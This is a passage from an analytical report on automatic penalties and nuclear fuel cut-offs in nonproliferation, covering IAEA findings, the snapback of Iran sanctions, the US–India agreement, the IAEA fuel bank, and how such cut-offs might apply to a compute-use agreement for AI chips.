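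Iran's case took much longer. In November 2003 the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that Iran had concealed many nuclear activities, in breach of its safeguards agreement. According to Mutalov, he chose words such as "breach" and "violation" to avoid an automatic referral. Britain, France and Germany, which were negotiating with Iran, agreed to delay a referral in return for a voluntary suspension of enrichment. The Board made its finding only in September 2005, after Iran had rejected a European offer and restarted a uranium conversion plant, and it left the timing of the report open until February 2006.

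The delay had some benefit, because Iran limited its enrichment work for much of those two years. But the suspension lasted only as long as Iran wanted it to, and meanwhile Iran finished the plant that would produce the gas for its centrifuges.

The Board has now made seven findings about six states.

| State | Origin of the case | Non-compliance finding | Report to the Security Council | Council's first response |
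|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Secret programme discovered after the 1991 Gulf War | July 1991 | Without delay | Condemned Iraq, which was already under sanctions |
| Romania | A new government disclosed its predecessor's plutonium work | 1992 | For information | No penalty |
| North Korea | Gaps in its 1992 declaration | April 1993 | Without delay | Asked it to reconsider leaving the NPT; sanctions in 2006 |
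| Libya | Its own announcement in December 2003 | March 2004 | For information | No penalty |
| Iran | Undeclared enrichment, documented in 2003 | September 2005 | February 2006 | Binding sanctions in December 2006 |
| Syria | A suspected reactor that Israel bombed in 2007 | June 2011 | Without delay | No penalty |
| Iran | Uranium traces at undeclared sites | June 2025 | September 2026 | A meeting in October 2026 |

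The IAEA Board acted quickly on Romania and Libya, where nobody was asking for punishment, and on Iraq, which had just lost a war. It took years to act on Iran and Syria. Fear of the consequences probably explains part of the difference, but the facts are also easier to establish when a state has confessed or been defeated.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance but postponed reporting it to the UN Security Council. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* notes that reporting the breach required another resolution. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) counts three postponements, in September and November 2025 and March 2026, although under the Statute the Board "shall" report non-compliance. The Board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Russia, China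 and Niger voted against.

A more drastic automatic penalty could make this avoidance worse. Suppose that, when the penalty is left open, the Board makes a finding in 90 percent of cases and governments then impose the penalty half the time. A violator that inspectors have caught has a 45 percent chance of being punished. If the penalty is automatic, every finding leads to punishment, but Board members may become more cautious about making one. If they make a finding in only 40 percent of cases, the chance of punishment falls to 40 percent. In this example, an automatic penalty improves deterrence only if the Board still makes a finding in more than 45 percent of cases.

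### Goldschmidt's resolution

Pierre Goldschmidt has spent two decades looking for an automatic consequence that governments would not try to avoid. *Priority Steps to Strengthen the Nonproliferation Regime* (Goldschmidt 2007) set out an earlier version of the general resolution he was still proposing in 2018. As in the later version, a state reported for non-compliance would suspend enrichment, reprocessing and similar work, and a second Council resolution would give inspectors wider access. The state could keep its nuclear power stations running, but nobody would deliver nuclear material to it unless all its declared material and facilities would stay under safeguards even if it left the NPT.

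This last measure is a conditional supply cut-off. A state could end it by accepting permanent safeguards, which would be a small burden for an honest government. Goldschmidt also wanted fuel guarantees for any working power station in the suspended state, so that the suspension would not threaten its electricity supply.

Goldschmidt proposed another general resolution for states that leave the NPT after a non-compliance finding. It would declare their withdrawal a threat to international peace, which is the legal basis for binding Security Council measures. It would also require them to give up the nuclear goods they had received as treaty members. At the time, Russia was preparing to fuel Iran's first nuclear power station, at Bushehr. Goldschmidt thought this would be irresponsible unless Iran accepted permanent safeguards there and agreed to return the fuel if it left the treaty.

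The first resolution avoids the word "sanctions". Goldschmidt thinks this would have changed events in 2003, because a referral would have brought only a mandatory suspension, and the three European governments would have had no reason to give up the referral in exchange for a voluntary suspension. He may be too optimistic about what a binding order would have achieved, since Iran continued enriching uranium after the Council ordered it to suspend enrichment in 2006.

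Goldschmidt's (2010) proposal for Iran alone was much harsher. In *Nuclear Prevention and Red Lines*, he suggested that the Security Council list strong sanctions that would take effect without another vote if Iran produced highly enriched uranium, separated plutonium or gave notice of leaving the NPT. He conceded that the Council had never adopted a preventive resolution of this kind.

These triggers are easier to verify than "non-compliance", but one of them shows how a state can avoid a penalty by staying just below a published threshold. Experts call uranium highly enriched at 20 percent or more, and the month before the paper appeared, Iran had begun enriching to just under 20 percent. Under the proposed resolution, Iran could have continued that work without penalty. It did not reach 60 percent until 2021, and if the Council had adopted the resolution and kept it in force, the sanctions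 would have begun by then at the latest.

### Objections to binding the Council

The veto is the most obvious difficulty. Goldschmidt says that his general resolution would let the five permanent members veto measures against any particular state, but would make it harder for them to avoid discussing the case. Keeping the veto also weakens the plan. He writes that the Security Council would "automatically" adopt the resolution on wider access, but he says in his reply to critics that any permanent member could veto it. Only the suspension of sensitive work and the condition on deliveries would take effect without a further vote.

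In 2018 he suggested a partial remedy for cases of withdrawal from the NPT. Each of the five permanent members would declare that it did not intend to veto sanctions against the departing state if no other permanent member objected. The declaration would not be legally binding, and two members acting together could still block sanctions. Russia and China have lately tended to vote together on such cases.

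Governments are also reluctant to let the Council legislate for cases that have not arisen. Each can imagine a rule being applied to a friend, though they may accept a rule more easily when they don't know whom it will affect. In 2017 the Council came close to binding itself in advance over North Korea. Resolution 2397 capped the country's oil imports and said that if North Korea launched another intercontinental missile, the Council "will take action to restrict further" its supply of petroleum.

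North Korea launched an intercontinental ballistic missile in March 2022. The United States drafted a resolution to lower the caps on oil exports to North Korea, and in May thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted for it, but Russia and China vetoed it. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine and its relations with the West had collapsed. Mutalov describes how Russia later came to rely on North Korean arms and troops. The Council had announced the supply cut-off clearly, but it had only promised to make another decision, and its members' interests had changed in the five years since.

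Others object that cases differ too much for one rule. Goldschmidt would treat any special report by the inspectors on a particular state as a report of non-compliance, whatever words it used, and send it to the Council. He advises against defining non-compliance at all. Board members could comment on the case but could not use a milder term to avoid the referral. South Korea and Egypt would presumably have gone to the Council under this rule, even though their actions look like errors caused by weak regulation. The automatic measures would leave power stations running, which would limit the damage to a confused but honest state.

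Goldschmidt's rule would move the pressure from the Board to the inspectors and the Director General, whom he trusts to judge objectively because they know the facts best. But in 2003 the Director General avoided the word "non-compliance" before the Board did, and attaching heavier consequences to his reports would give his successors more reason to write cautiously.

Critics add that governments would be less likely to confess past violations. Goldschmidt replies that a state which confessed and cooperated would face only a temporary suspension, and he points to Libya, which suffered no penalty in 2004. His answer is fair for states without an enrichment plant, but a state with one would give up something it valued by confessing.

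Goldschmidt's most recent version, in *Why is the UN secretary-general so worried about Gaza but not Ukraine?* (2024), has little chance of adoption. It would have the Security Council declare any withdrawal from the NPT and any nuclear test a threat to peace, and it includes rules on nuclear attacks and the seizure of power stations. Goldschmidt expects Russia to veto it and wants a vote mainly to make governments reveal their positions.

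### How snapback reverses the veto

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran dealt with the veto more cleverly. Iran accepted limits on its programme, and in return the Security Council lifted the sanctions it had imposed since 2006. Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran cheated, so Resolution 2231, which endorsed the agreement, let the old sanctions return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

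Security Council sanctions normally need votes from nine of the fifteen members and no veto from a permanent member. Under snapback, sanctions returned unless the Council voted to continue the relief, which also required nine votes and no veto. Britain, France or the United States could therefore block continued relief alone, while Russia and China could not veto the return of sanctions. The table shows the procedure and how it ran in 2025.

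| What Resolution 2231 provided | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A party to the agreement tells the Council that another party is seriously failing to keep its commitments | Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August |
| If no member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must do so | South Korea, which held the presidency in September, put forward the text |
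| The Council votes within thirty days of the notification | On 19 September four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained |
| If no such resolution has passed after thirty days, the old sanctions return | They returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time |
| If nobody has restored the sanctions by 18 October 2025, the resolution expires | The Europeans finished three weeks before the deadline |

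On 26 September, Russia and China's attempt to delay the sanctions for six months also received only four votes. No Western government needed to use its veto in either vote, because the other side was five votes short.

A party could begin snapback without a Board finding, proof or a majority, so no one had to use the forbidden word. The main risk was that a party might trigger it without good reason. The text partly offset this by letting Iran treat restored sanctions as grounds for ending its own commitments.

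The Europeans nevertheless waited six years. Iran began exceeding the agreed limits in mid-2019, after the United States had left the agreement and restored its own sanctions. Britain, France and Germany started the agreement's dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not take the case to the Council. They still hoped to save the agreement, and snapback would restore all the old resolutions together, with no lighter option. It could also be used only once, after which they would have nothing left to threaten.

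The expiry date eventually forced the Europeans to decide. In the summer of 2025 they offered to postpone it if Iran returned to talks, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium. Iran did not satisfy these conditions. Without the deadline, the Europeans might well have gone on waiting, because they could always have acted later.

It is hard to say whether snapback had deterred Iran before then. Iran kept to the limits for more than three years, but it had good reason to do so anyway while it expected sanctions relief. By the time it exceeded them, American sanctions had already removed most of what it had gained from the agreement, so it had little more to lose from the return of UN sanctions. The restored resolutions also exempted fuel for light-water reactors such as Bushehr, the part of Iran's nuclear industry that depended most on a foreign supplier.

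### Two versions of the law

Russia and China refused to recognise the result. In September 2026 their envoys argued that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the old sanctions had never returned (Mehr News Agency, *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*). Iran takes the same view. In a speech reprinted by Kayhan, an Iranian envoy says that the three European governments had broken their own promises under the agreement and so had no standing to use its procedure (*قدردانی ایران از وتوی چین و روسیه علیه سوءاستفاده آمریکا*).

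The Europeans had used a similar argument against the United States in 2020. Their position in 2025 was stronger, because they had never left the agreement. Resolution 2231, however, did not say who would settle a dispute over standing. The Council was the natural body to decide, but its permanent members were the parties to the dispute.

The disagreement soon affected enforcement. A Council committee named after Resolution 1737 of 2006 was supposed to oversee the restored sanctions with help from a panel of experts. Tehran Times' *End of the ‘unipolar order’* reports that the committee has not been able to meet because the Council could not agree on a chair. Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that no panel members were ever approved.

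On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for a year. Russia and China vetoed the draft, which received eleven votes in favour and two abstentions (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). Under snapback, a veto could not stop the sanctions from returning, but extending the panel's mandate required an ordinary resolution, which a veto could block.

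Britain maintains, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*, that the sanctions are fully in force and bind every UN member, although the panel will no longer operate. JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel* reports that the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, pointed out that the UN's own website lists them as active. He also announced plans for a monitoring panel outside the Council. Eleven governments set up such a group for North Korea in 2024, after Russia vetoed the UN panel for that country. Such a group can publish evidence but cannot make an unwilling country enforce the sanctions.

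The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) quotes Waltz as saying that Russia sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025. If he is right, a permanent member of the Security Council armed Iran just after the Council's arms embargo had, in the view of Western governments, come back into force. Snapback could restore a legal duty to stop supplying Iran, but the governments most able to supply it denied that the duty existed.

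### Iran after the penalties returned

Iran recalled its ambassadors from London, Paris and Berlin when the sanctions came back. It had already suspended cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025. In November it cancelled a ten-week-old arrangement for resuming inspections.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear sites. When the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council that September, Iran's Foreign Ministry called the decision "fundamentally irrelevant" and blamed the inspectors' loss of access on the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The original finding concerned uranium traces that Iran had failed to explain for years before the bombing, but the attacks gave Iran a serious argument about later inspections.

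Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) quotes Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group calling the referral "an exercise in futility". Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the Council met on 27 October and that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, asked Iran for immediate access.

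In mid-November the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). This meets the lower threshold for action in the 1972 model agreement, though it does not mean that Iran has diverted any material. At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States and the three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

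Iran's conditions concern the war rather than the sanctions. A deputy foreign minister said that month that inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's demands had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Grossi had said in October that he saw no sign of Iran trying to rebuild those sites. Two wars, a naval blockade and heavy American sanctions have also put pressure on Iran, so nobody can isolate the effect of the restored UN sanctions.

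Inspectors visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter, and that reactor runs on Russian fuel. A government that wants fuel deliveries to continue has reason to keep the reactor they fuel under safeguards, even while it shuts inspectors out elsewhere. But Bushehr was undamaged and of little use for a weapon, so Iran gave up very little by letting inspectors in.

### What can be made automatic

Under both snapback and the Pressler amendment, the penalty applied by default. Governments had to act openly to continue supply or sanctions relief, and they needed no new agreement to punish. The other penalties depended on somebody recognising that a trigger had been met, or on a new vote, which could be blocked.

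| Penalty | What happened if nobody acted | How governments responded |
|---|---|---|
| Pressler amendment | American aid stopped | Presidents certified Pakistan five times, then declined |
| Glenn amendment | The penalties took effect once the president reported a test | Clinton imposed them within days; Congress soon allowed waivers |
| Report after an IAEA finding | The case stayed with the Board | The Board avoided the finding in 1993 and delayed the report in 2005 and 2025 |
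| Oil cut in Resolution 2397 | The existing caps stayed in place | Russia and China vetoed the cut |
| Snapback in Resolution 2231 | UN sanctions returned after notification | Europe waited six years to use it; Russia and China rejected the result |

A supplier can most easily automate the penalties it controls itself. It can let an export licence lapse on a fixed date, or order its customs officers to hold a shipment while inspectors are denied access. A group of states can commit to meeting by a deadline and decide in advance whether supporters or opponents of a penalty will need the votes. It can also set expiry dates that force a decision, as the October 2025 expiry date did.

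The judgement that a breach has occurred is much harder to automate. Drafters can reduce the need for it by choosing obvious triggers, such as a nuclear explosion or the expulsion of inspectors. But the most obvious events tend to come late, when the state may already have a bomb. Earlier signs, such as uranium particles or missing records, need interpretation, and whoever interprets them will know that finding a breach would trigger the cut-off.

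The drafters also cannot oblige other suppliers to stop selling, or ensure that a monitoring panel continues if its mandate needs regular renewal. They could at least give the panel the same term as the sanctions, so that ending it early would require a vote. A legislature can also undo its own rule, as Congress did for India and Pakistan, though it has to do so in public.

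## Does it matter whether a cut-off is presented as a punishment or as a condition of supply?

A supplier that wants to stop sending reactor fuel to a country that cheats can present the cut-off in several ways. It can call the cut-off a penalty for wrongdoing. It can make inspectors' access a condition of delivery in the supply contract, so that it never agreed to deliver fuel without inspections. Or it can reserve the fuel for countries in good standing, so that a country that loses its standing no longer qualifies.

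Whether a cut-off is presented as a punishment or as a condition of supply affects what the supplier has to prove, what the customer may lawfully do in return, and whether the customer's government can get the terms through its own parliament, even though the reactor runs short of fuel either way.

### When a supplier may lawfully stop

The legal position depends first on whether the supplier was obliged to provide the fuel. If it was not, refusing to sell is retorsion, which the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, defines in *Countermeasures* as unfriendly conduct that breaks no obligation. The Commission's examples include embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. The supplier need not prove a breach, offer to negotiate or resume deliveries once the customer complies. Trade law would restrict some embargoes, but the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade exempts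 security measures concerning fissionable material.

A supplier that did promise the fuel needs a legal ground for stopping, unless the Security Council orders it to stop.

| Ground | When the supplier can use it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| A clause in the agreement | When the event named in the clause occurs | Whatever the parties wrote |
| Material breach, under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention | When the customer repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose | The breach must be of the same treaty; normally three months' notice |
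| Countermeasure | When the customer has committed a wrongful act that injures the supplier | Proportionate, temporary and as reversible as possible |

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) lets one party end or suspend a treaty between two countries if the other commits a material breach. A supplier whose customer hides an enrichment plant can't use this rule to end a fuel agreement unless the agreement required the customer to comply honestly with safeguards. The United States had this problem with its agreement to supply fuel for India's Tarapur reactors, because India's 1974 nuclear test didn't break any of the agreement's terms. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, ending it also frees both sides from their obligations under it, including any promise by the customer to use the fuel peacefully.

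A countermeasure is an act that would normally break a promise but is lawful as a response to someone else's wrong. The supplier must first demand that the customer comply, and must offer to negotiate. If the supplier has misjudged the facts, it becomes the wrongdoer. The Commission regards countermeasures by states not injured by the breach as controversial. A supplier could reasonably argue that a secret weapons programme injures every member of the NPT because it is a disarmament treaty, but the customer would certainly dispute this.

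The Commission's commentary states that countermeasures are meant to bring the other state back into compliance, not to punish it, and must end once it complies. If a government owes fuel and announces that it will withhold it permanently as a penalty, the cut-off would therefore not qualify as a countermeasure. Most triggers in section 129 of the US Atomic Energy Act have no expiry date, so a cut-off under that section would be hard to defend as a countermeasure. It would need to be retorsion or rest on a clause that the customer had accepted.

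A clause is by far the safest of these for a standing commitment. The customer agrees to it beforehand, it can take effect without a demand or negotiations, and the parties can choose a trigger that is easy to observe.

### Is there a right to nuclear fuel?

Customers have often argued that they have a right to nuclear supply. Article IV of the NPT recognizes members' "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits them to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. If that amounts to a duty to supply, a cut-off withholds something the customer is owed. Otherwise, a supplier that has made no other commitment to supply can refuse a sale as retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act.

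Goodman (2026), in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, reads the article narrowly. During the treaty negotiations, several countries proposed amendments that would have created a right to fuel-cycle technology and a duty to supply fuel, but these failed. The United States also made clear that the exchange would not override export controls or compel anyone to sell. Goodman worked on nuclear policy at the State Department for thirty years, so this reading is close to the American government's view, but the rejected amendments are strong evidence regardless of who cites them.

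Many developing countries read the article more broadly. They object that suppliers restrict enrichment and reprocessing as "sensitive" technologies although the treaty makes no such distinction. Pandey (2026), in an Indian policy brief, describes how Iran challenged the denial of these technologies and used the 2015 agreement to normalise its own enrichment under safeguards. Pandey finds this unusual but perhaps not entirely wrong. Goodman agrees that the treaty generally permits enrichment under safeguards. The disagreement is over whether other states must help. The text gives customers some support on this point, because a supplier that refused all trade with a fully compliant member could hardly claim to be facilitating exchange.

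A violator has a weaker case, since the right covers only peaceful activities that conform to Articles I and II, the treaty's bans on spreading and acquiring weapons. Goodman says members must also exercise the right under the inspections that Article III requires. But Article IV's first paragraph doesn't mention Article III, so a state with badly kept accounts and no weapons programme could argue that it still had the full right. Drafters who set a low trigger for a cut-off should expect this argument.

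The dispute has made some customers suspicious even of offers. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed reliable access to reactor fuel for countries that gave up enrichment and reprocessing. The offer was fairly generous to a country with no plants for either, but some governments saw it as an attempt to take away a right, according to Goodman.

A dispute over one sentence contributed to the failure of the NPT's review conference in May 2026. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the final draft included the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." Iran, like every other member without nuclear weapons, had accepted almost exactly that duty when it joined the treaty. But it refused to be singled out, and the United States would not remove the sentence. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned the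 attacks on its nuclear sites.

### The US–India agreement

India and the United States solved a similar problem by not mentioning it. In July 2005 they announced that they would resume civil nuclear trade, which American law had made almost impossible because India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT. Congress passed the Hyde Act in December 2006, which let the president exempt an agreement with India from several legal requirements. The two governments settled the agreement's text in July 2007, and President Bush sent it to Congress on 10 September 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. The two countries signed the agreement that October.

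India wanted protection against another fuel cut-off like the one at Tarapur. The agreement's text, published in the U.S. Department of State's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007), provides much of it. The United States would support an Indian reserve of fuel "to guard against any disruption of supply over the lifetime of India's reactors". If supplies still failed, the two governments would convene friendly suppliers, such as Russia, France and Britain, to restore them. India would put its civilian reactors under permanent safeguards, but could take undefined "corrective measures" to keep them running if foreign fuel stopped.

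The agreement between the United States and India does not mention nuclear tests. Either government can end it on a year's notice, for any reason it states, and can stop cooperating sooner if it decides that consultations have failed. Both must consider whether the other acted out of serious concern about its security or in response to similar acts by other states. India could presumably cite this provision if it tested after China or Pakistan did. The United States could demand its exports back, but would have to pay India their fair market value and the costs of removing them.

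The penalty for testing was in American law instead. Both section 129 and the Hyde Act require nuclear exports to stop if India tests again, although the president can waive the ban. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Advances* reports an August 2007 interview in which the chief American negotiator, Nicholas Burns, said that India had a sovereign right to test and that, if it did, the American president would have the right to end the agreement.

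Each government emphasised a different half. The Carnegie Endowment's *Minding the Gaps* (2008) compares what they said at home.

| Question | The agreement's text | American officials to Congress | Indian leaders and officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to supply if India tests? | No mention of tests | The United States could stop everything immediately, including fuel | The agreement does not affect India's right to test |
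| How quickly could supply stop? | A year's notice, or sooner if talks fail | Notice and stoppage could come at once | Cooperation "cannot be stopped abruptly" |
| Would Washington help India to find other fuel? | It would bring friendly suppliers together | Only if India was not at fault | The assurances would keep the reactors running |
| How large may the fuel reserve be? | Large enough to guard against disruption for the reactors' lifetime | To be settled later, on practical grounds | Enough for the reactors' lifetime |

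The American answers dated from January 2008, but the State Department had asked Congress to keep them confidential, and a committee chairman did not publish them until September. A few days later Bush told Congress that the fuel assurances were political commitments and not legally binding. The Indian government replied that only the agreed text bound it.

The difference matters legally because it determines whether the supplier owed the fuel. On the American reading of the agreement with India, Washington promised a framework for trade and can stop deliveries as it likes. The Indian journalist Varadarajan (2007) pointed to a clause in the termination article that preserves India's rights under the fuel assurances, and to India's right to respond "on the safeguards front" if American action interrupted supply.

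There is a similar argument about American law. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (1969), a state can't excuse its failure to perform a treaty by pointing to its own legislation. The American nuclear agreement with China of 1985 repeats that principle. The one with India leaves it out, and provides that each side will carry out the agreement in accordance with its national laws. An Indian lawyer could answer that another article still requires good faith and respect for international law. (Neither country has joined the Vienna Convention, though the agreement borrows its definition of a material breach.)

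Critics in the United States and India came to opposite conclusions about who had won. The Federation of American Scientists complained in *India Gets a Deal* that Washington would use its influence to protect India from supply pressure even after a nuclear test. Chellaney (2007) complained in *Text of U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Accord Released* that India would depend on a supplier that could suspend everything at once and need not arrange a replacement.

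The vagueness probably saved the agreement. In July 2008 the Indian government lost its left-wing allies over the deal and survived a confidence vote by only 275 to 256. It would very likely have lost if the agreement had included a clause that openly punished India for testing, although American law already contained one. The US Congress might well have rejected a text that promised India fuel after a test.

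But the vagueness also weakens the threat. An Indian government that believed its own account would put the chance of losing supply well below what American law implies. A lifetime reserve would weaken the threat even more, because the losses begin only when stocks run out. In the earlier example, a country that lost 6 units a year and needed four years to replace its supplier would lose 18 units with one year's fuel in store, 6 with three years' and nothing with four. The Hyde Act calls for limiting the reserve to "reasonable reactor operating requirements", but American officials told Congress that the two governments had not discussed what that meant.

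India might still treat a cut-off as a release from inspections under the agreement. The safeguards survive termination, but so does the paragraph on corrective measures. Carnegie notes that these measures probably include running eight Indian-built reactors on India's own fuel without inspectors.

India has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, but this is weak evidence of the clause's effect. India had declared a moratorium years before the agreement, and it buys uranium mainly from countries such as Russia and Kazakhstan. American companies had still not built a reactor there by the end of 2025. An American ban would therefore hurt India mainly if other suppliers joined it. The Hyde Act directs Washington to urge them to do so.

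### A reserve for states in good standing

The IAEA states the conditions for using its fuel bank in Kazakhstan positively, as requirements a country must meet to be supplied. The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-governmental organisation, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if others gave $100 million (Arms Control Association, 2015). The United States, the European Union, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Norway provided that $100 million. The IAEA's Board approved the bank in December 2010, and the first uranium arrived in October 2019.

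The IAEA will sell to a member state if:

- exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of low-enriched uranium to one of its power stations
- it can't get the uranium on the market, from another government or by any other means
- the IAEA's latest annual safeguards report found no diversion of its declared nuclear material
- the Board is not considering any issue about safeguards in that state
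- it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement that will cover the uranium

The Director General decides whether a state qualifies. The buyer pays the full cost of restocking the bank and may use the uranium only for power reactor fuel. It may not enrich the uranium further, reprocess it or pass it on unless the IAEA agrees.

The fourth condition sets a far lower trigger than a finding of non-compliance. Under the bank's rules, South Korea would have lost access in 2004 as soon as the Board took up its undeclared experiments, though the Board never found it in non-compliance. Nobody would have had to accuse it of anything, and it would have qualified again once the Board closed the matter. In 1993 the Board spent five weeks avoiding the word "non-compliance" in North Korea's case, but under the same rules North Korea would have lost access as soon as the Board discussed the case.

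With such a low trigger, an honest state could become ineligible because other governments raised a doubtful allegation, and it would get no fuel from the bank while the Board investigated. This would hurt only a state whose ordinary supply had already failed, so the strict rule is tolerable for a reserve of last resort. If the same rule applied to a country's normal deliveries, it would produce many more of the false alarms that weaken deterrence.

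The bank also avoids the dispute over Bush's 2004 offer. The IAEA specifies that the bank's existence doesn't affect a member's right to develop its own fuel-cycle facilities, so a state with an enrichment plant can still apply. But the bank does make such a plant harder to justify. According to the Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan* (2026), former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz argues that the bank leaves states that want to enrich uranium having to explain why they would pay for an expensive plant if the fuel is available without one.

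No state appears to have drawn on the bank. *Kazakhstanskaya Pravda* (2026), a Kazakh government newspaper, reported in January that the bank held 90 tonnes in 60 cylinders. When several European countries turned away from Russian fuel after 2022, they found other commercial suppliers. The lack of use is not necessarily a failure, because an insurance policy can reassure people who never claim on it, and the IAEA's staff described the bank as "designed to be used rarely" in a 2010 memo that the Arms Control Association quotes. But nobody knows whether the bank has reassured any state enough to give up plans for enrichment.

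The bank's help would in any case be limited, because its stock is enough for only one full load of a standard large reactor. The stock is uranium hexafluoride, which a factory must turn into fuel assemblies of the right design, so the bank can't help a country whose only assembly maker has stopped selling. Russia, Britain and the United States have separate reserves or guarantees, which widen the choice somewhat.

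Still, such a guarantee strengthens the threat in principle, because it lowers r, the chance that a country loses its supply even though it complies. In the earlier example, a 10 percent chance reduced the average loss from cheating to 9.7, just too little to deter a breach worth 10. If the bank covered half of those unjustified interruptions, the figure would rise to about 10.3. A supplier gets this effect only if it keeps the reserve open to customers it has quarrelled with over other matters.

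### Threats, promises and losses

Economists would expect the presentation to make no difference, because a government that gets fuel if it complies and none if it cheats faces the same choice whether its supplier calls this a threat or a promise. Schelling pointed out one real difference, which is that the sender bears the burden of carrying out a threat when it fails and of keeping a promise when it succeeds. For fuel even this difference is small, since the customer pays for what it receives.

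Psychologists have found that people's choices depend partly on how an outcome is described. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and that losses weigh more than equal gains. Later estimates often put the ratio at around two to one. If governments behaved this way, a cut-off with an average loss of 7.2 would weigh 14.4 if they saw it as losing their fuel, but only 7.2 if they saw it as missing a benefit. A breach worth 10 would then be worthwhile only if they saw the cut-off as a missed benefit.

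Experiments on pay give a rough idea of how large the effect is. Roland Fryer, Steven Levitt and colleagues gave some teachers near Chicago a bonus in advance, which they had to return if their pupils did badly, and promised others the same bonus at the end of the year. Pupils' mathematics results improved markedly only when the teachers stood to lose money they already had. But Paul Ferraro and J. Dustin Tracy (2022) pooled experiments of this kind and found a moderate effect in laboratories and almost none in real workplaces.

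The Chicago experiment also changed more than the words, because the teachers in one group actually held the money. The political scientist David Baldwin similarly argued in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971) that whether a government feels punished or merely unrewarded depends on what it had come to expect, and that a reward that continues long enough becomes something it can lose. A country that has run its power stations on foreign fuel for twenty years will experience a stoppage as a loss, whether the contract calls it a penalty or an unmet condition, while a country still waiting for its first delivery probably won't.

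Loss aversion can also work against the supplier. People who expect to lose whatever they do tend to gamble, and a government that wants a bomb because it fears attack is also trying to avoid a loss, which it may weigh twice as heavily as an equal gain. None of these experiments involved officials deciding about weapons, and it's impossible to tell from the nuclear record how much of a threat's effect came from its wording and how much from its size.

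The wording therefore probably has little direct effect on whether a government cheats. There is better evidence that it affects whether governments accept an offer, though this comes from a few negotiations. India's government could defend an agreement that contained no penalty, and some governments rejected the 2004 offer because of what they thought it implied about their rights.

Wording may also affect deterrence indirectly, by changing how willing officials are to act. Suppose inspectors catch 60 percent of cheats, and a state would gain 5 from a breach but lose 18 from a cut-off. If the Board must condemn the state before supply stops, and does so in only 40 percent of proven cases, the average loss is 4.3, which is too small to deter a breach. If a neutrally worded condition leads officials to stop supply in 60 percent of proven cases, the average loss rises to 6.5, which exceeds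 the gain.

Neutral wording might lead a government to think it can build a bomb without shame as long as it accepts the agreed end of deliveries, much as the Haifa parents treated their fine as a price for being late. Drafters can guard against this by calling the stoppage a condition of supply and stating separately that the conduct behind it breaks the treaty. They should also name the trigger, which India and the United States did not do, because a condition can't deter a customer whose government denies that it exists.

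## How would a cut-off work in an agreement on compute use?

Several groups of researchers want governments to limit how much computing power, or compute, anyone may use to train an AI system, and to enforce the limit partly by controlling the supply of chips. A compute-use agreement would cap the use of large amounts of compute or set conditions on it. A state that broke the agreement could lose its deliveries of new chips, or its permission to run the chips it already has.

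### Why chips

Developers train the most capable AI systems by running thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months. Belfield (2024) estimates in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2 needed four years earlier. Training on this scale requires large data centres, which are hard to hide, and chips that come from very few suppliers.

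Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe how few companies advanced chips depend on. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control have more suppliers, between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each good by Belfield's count. Controls on chips could also be narrow, because Belfield and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is among the most advanced AI chips.

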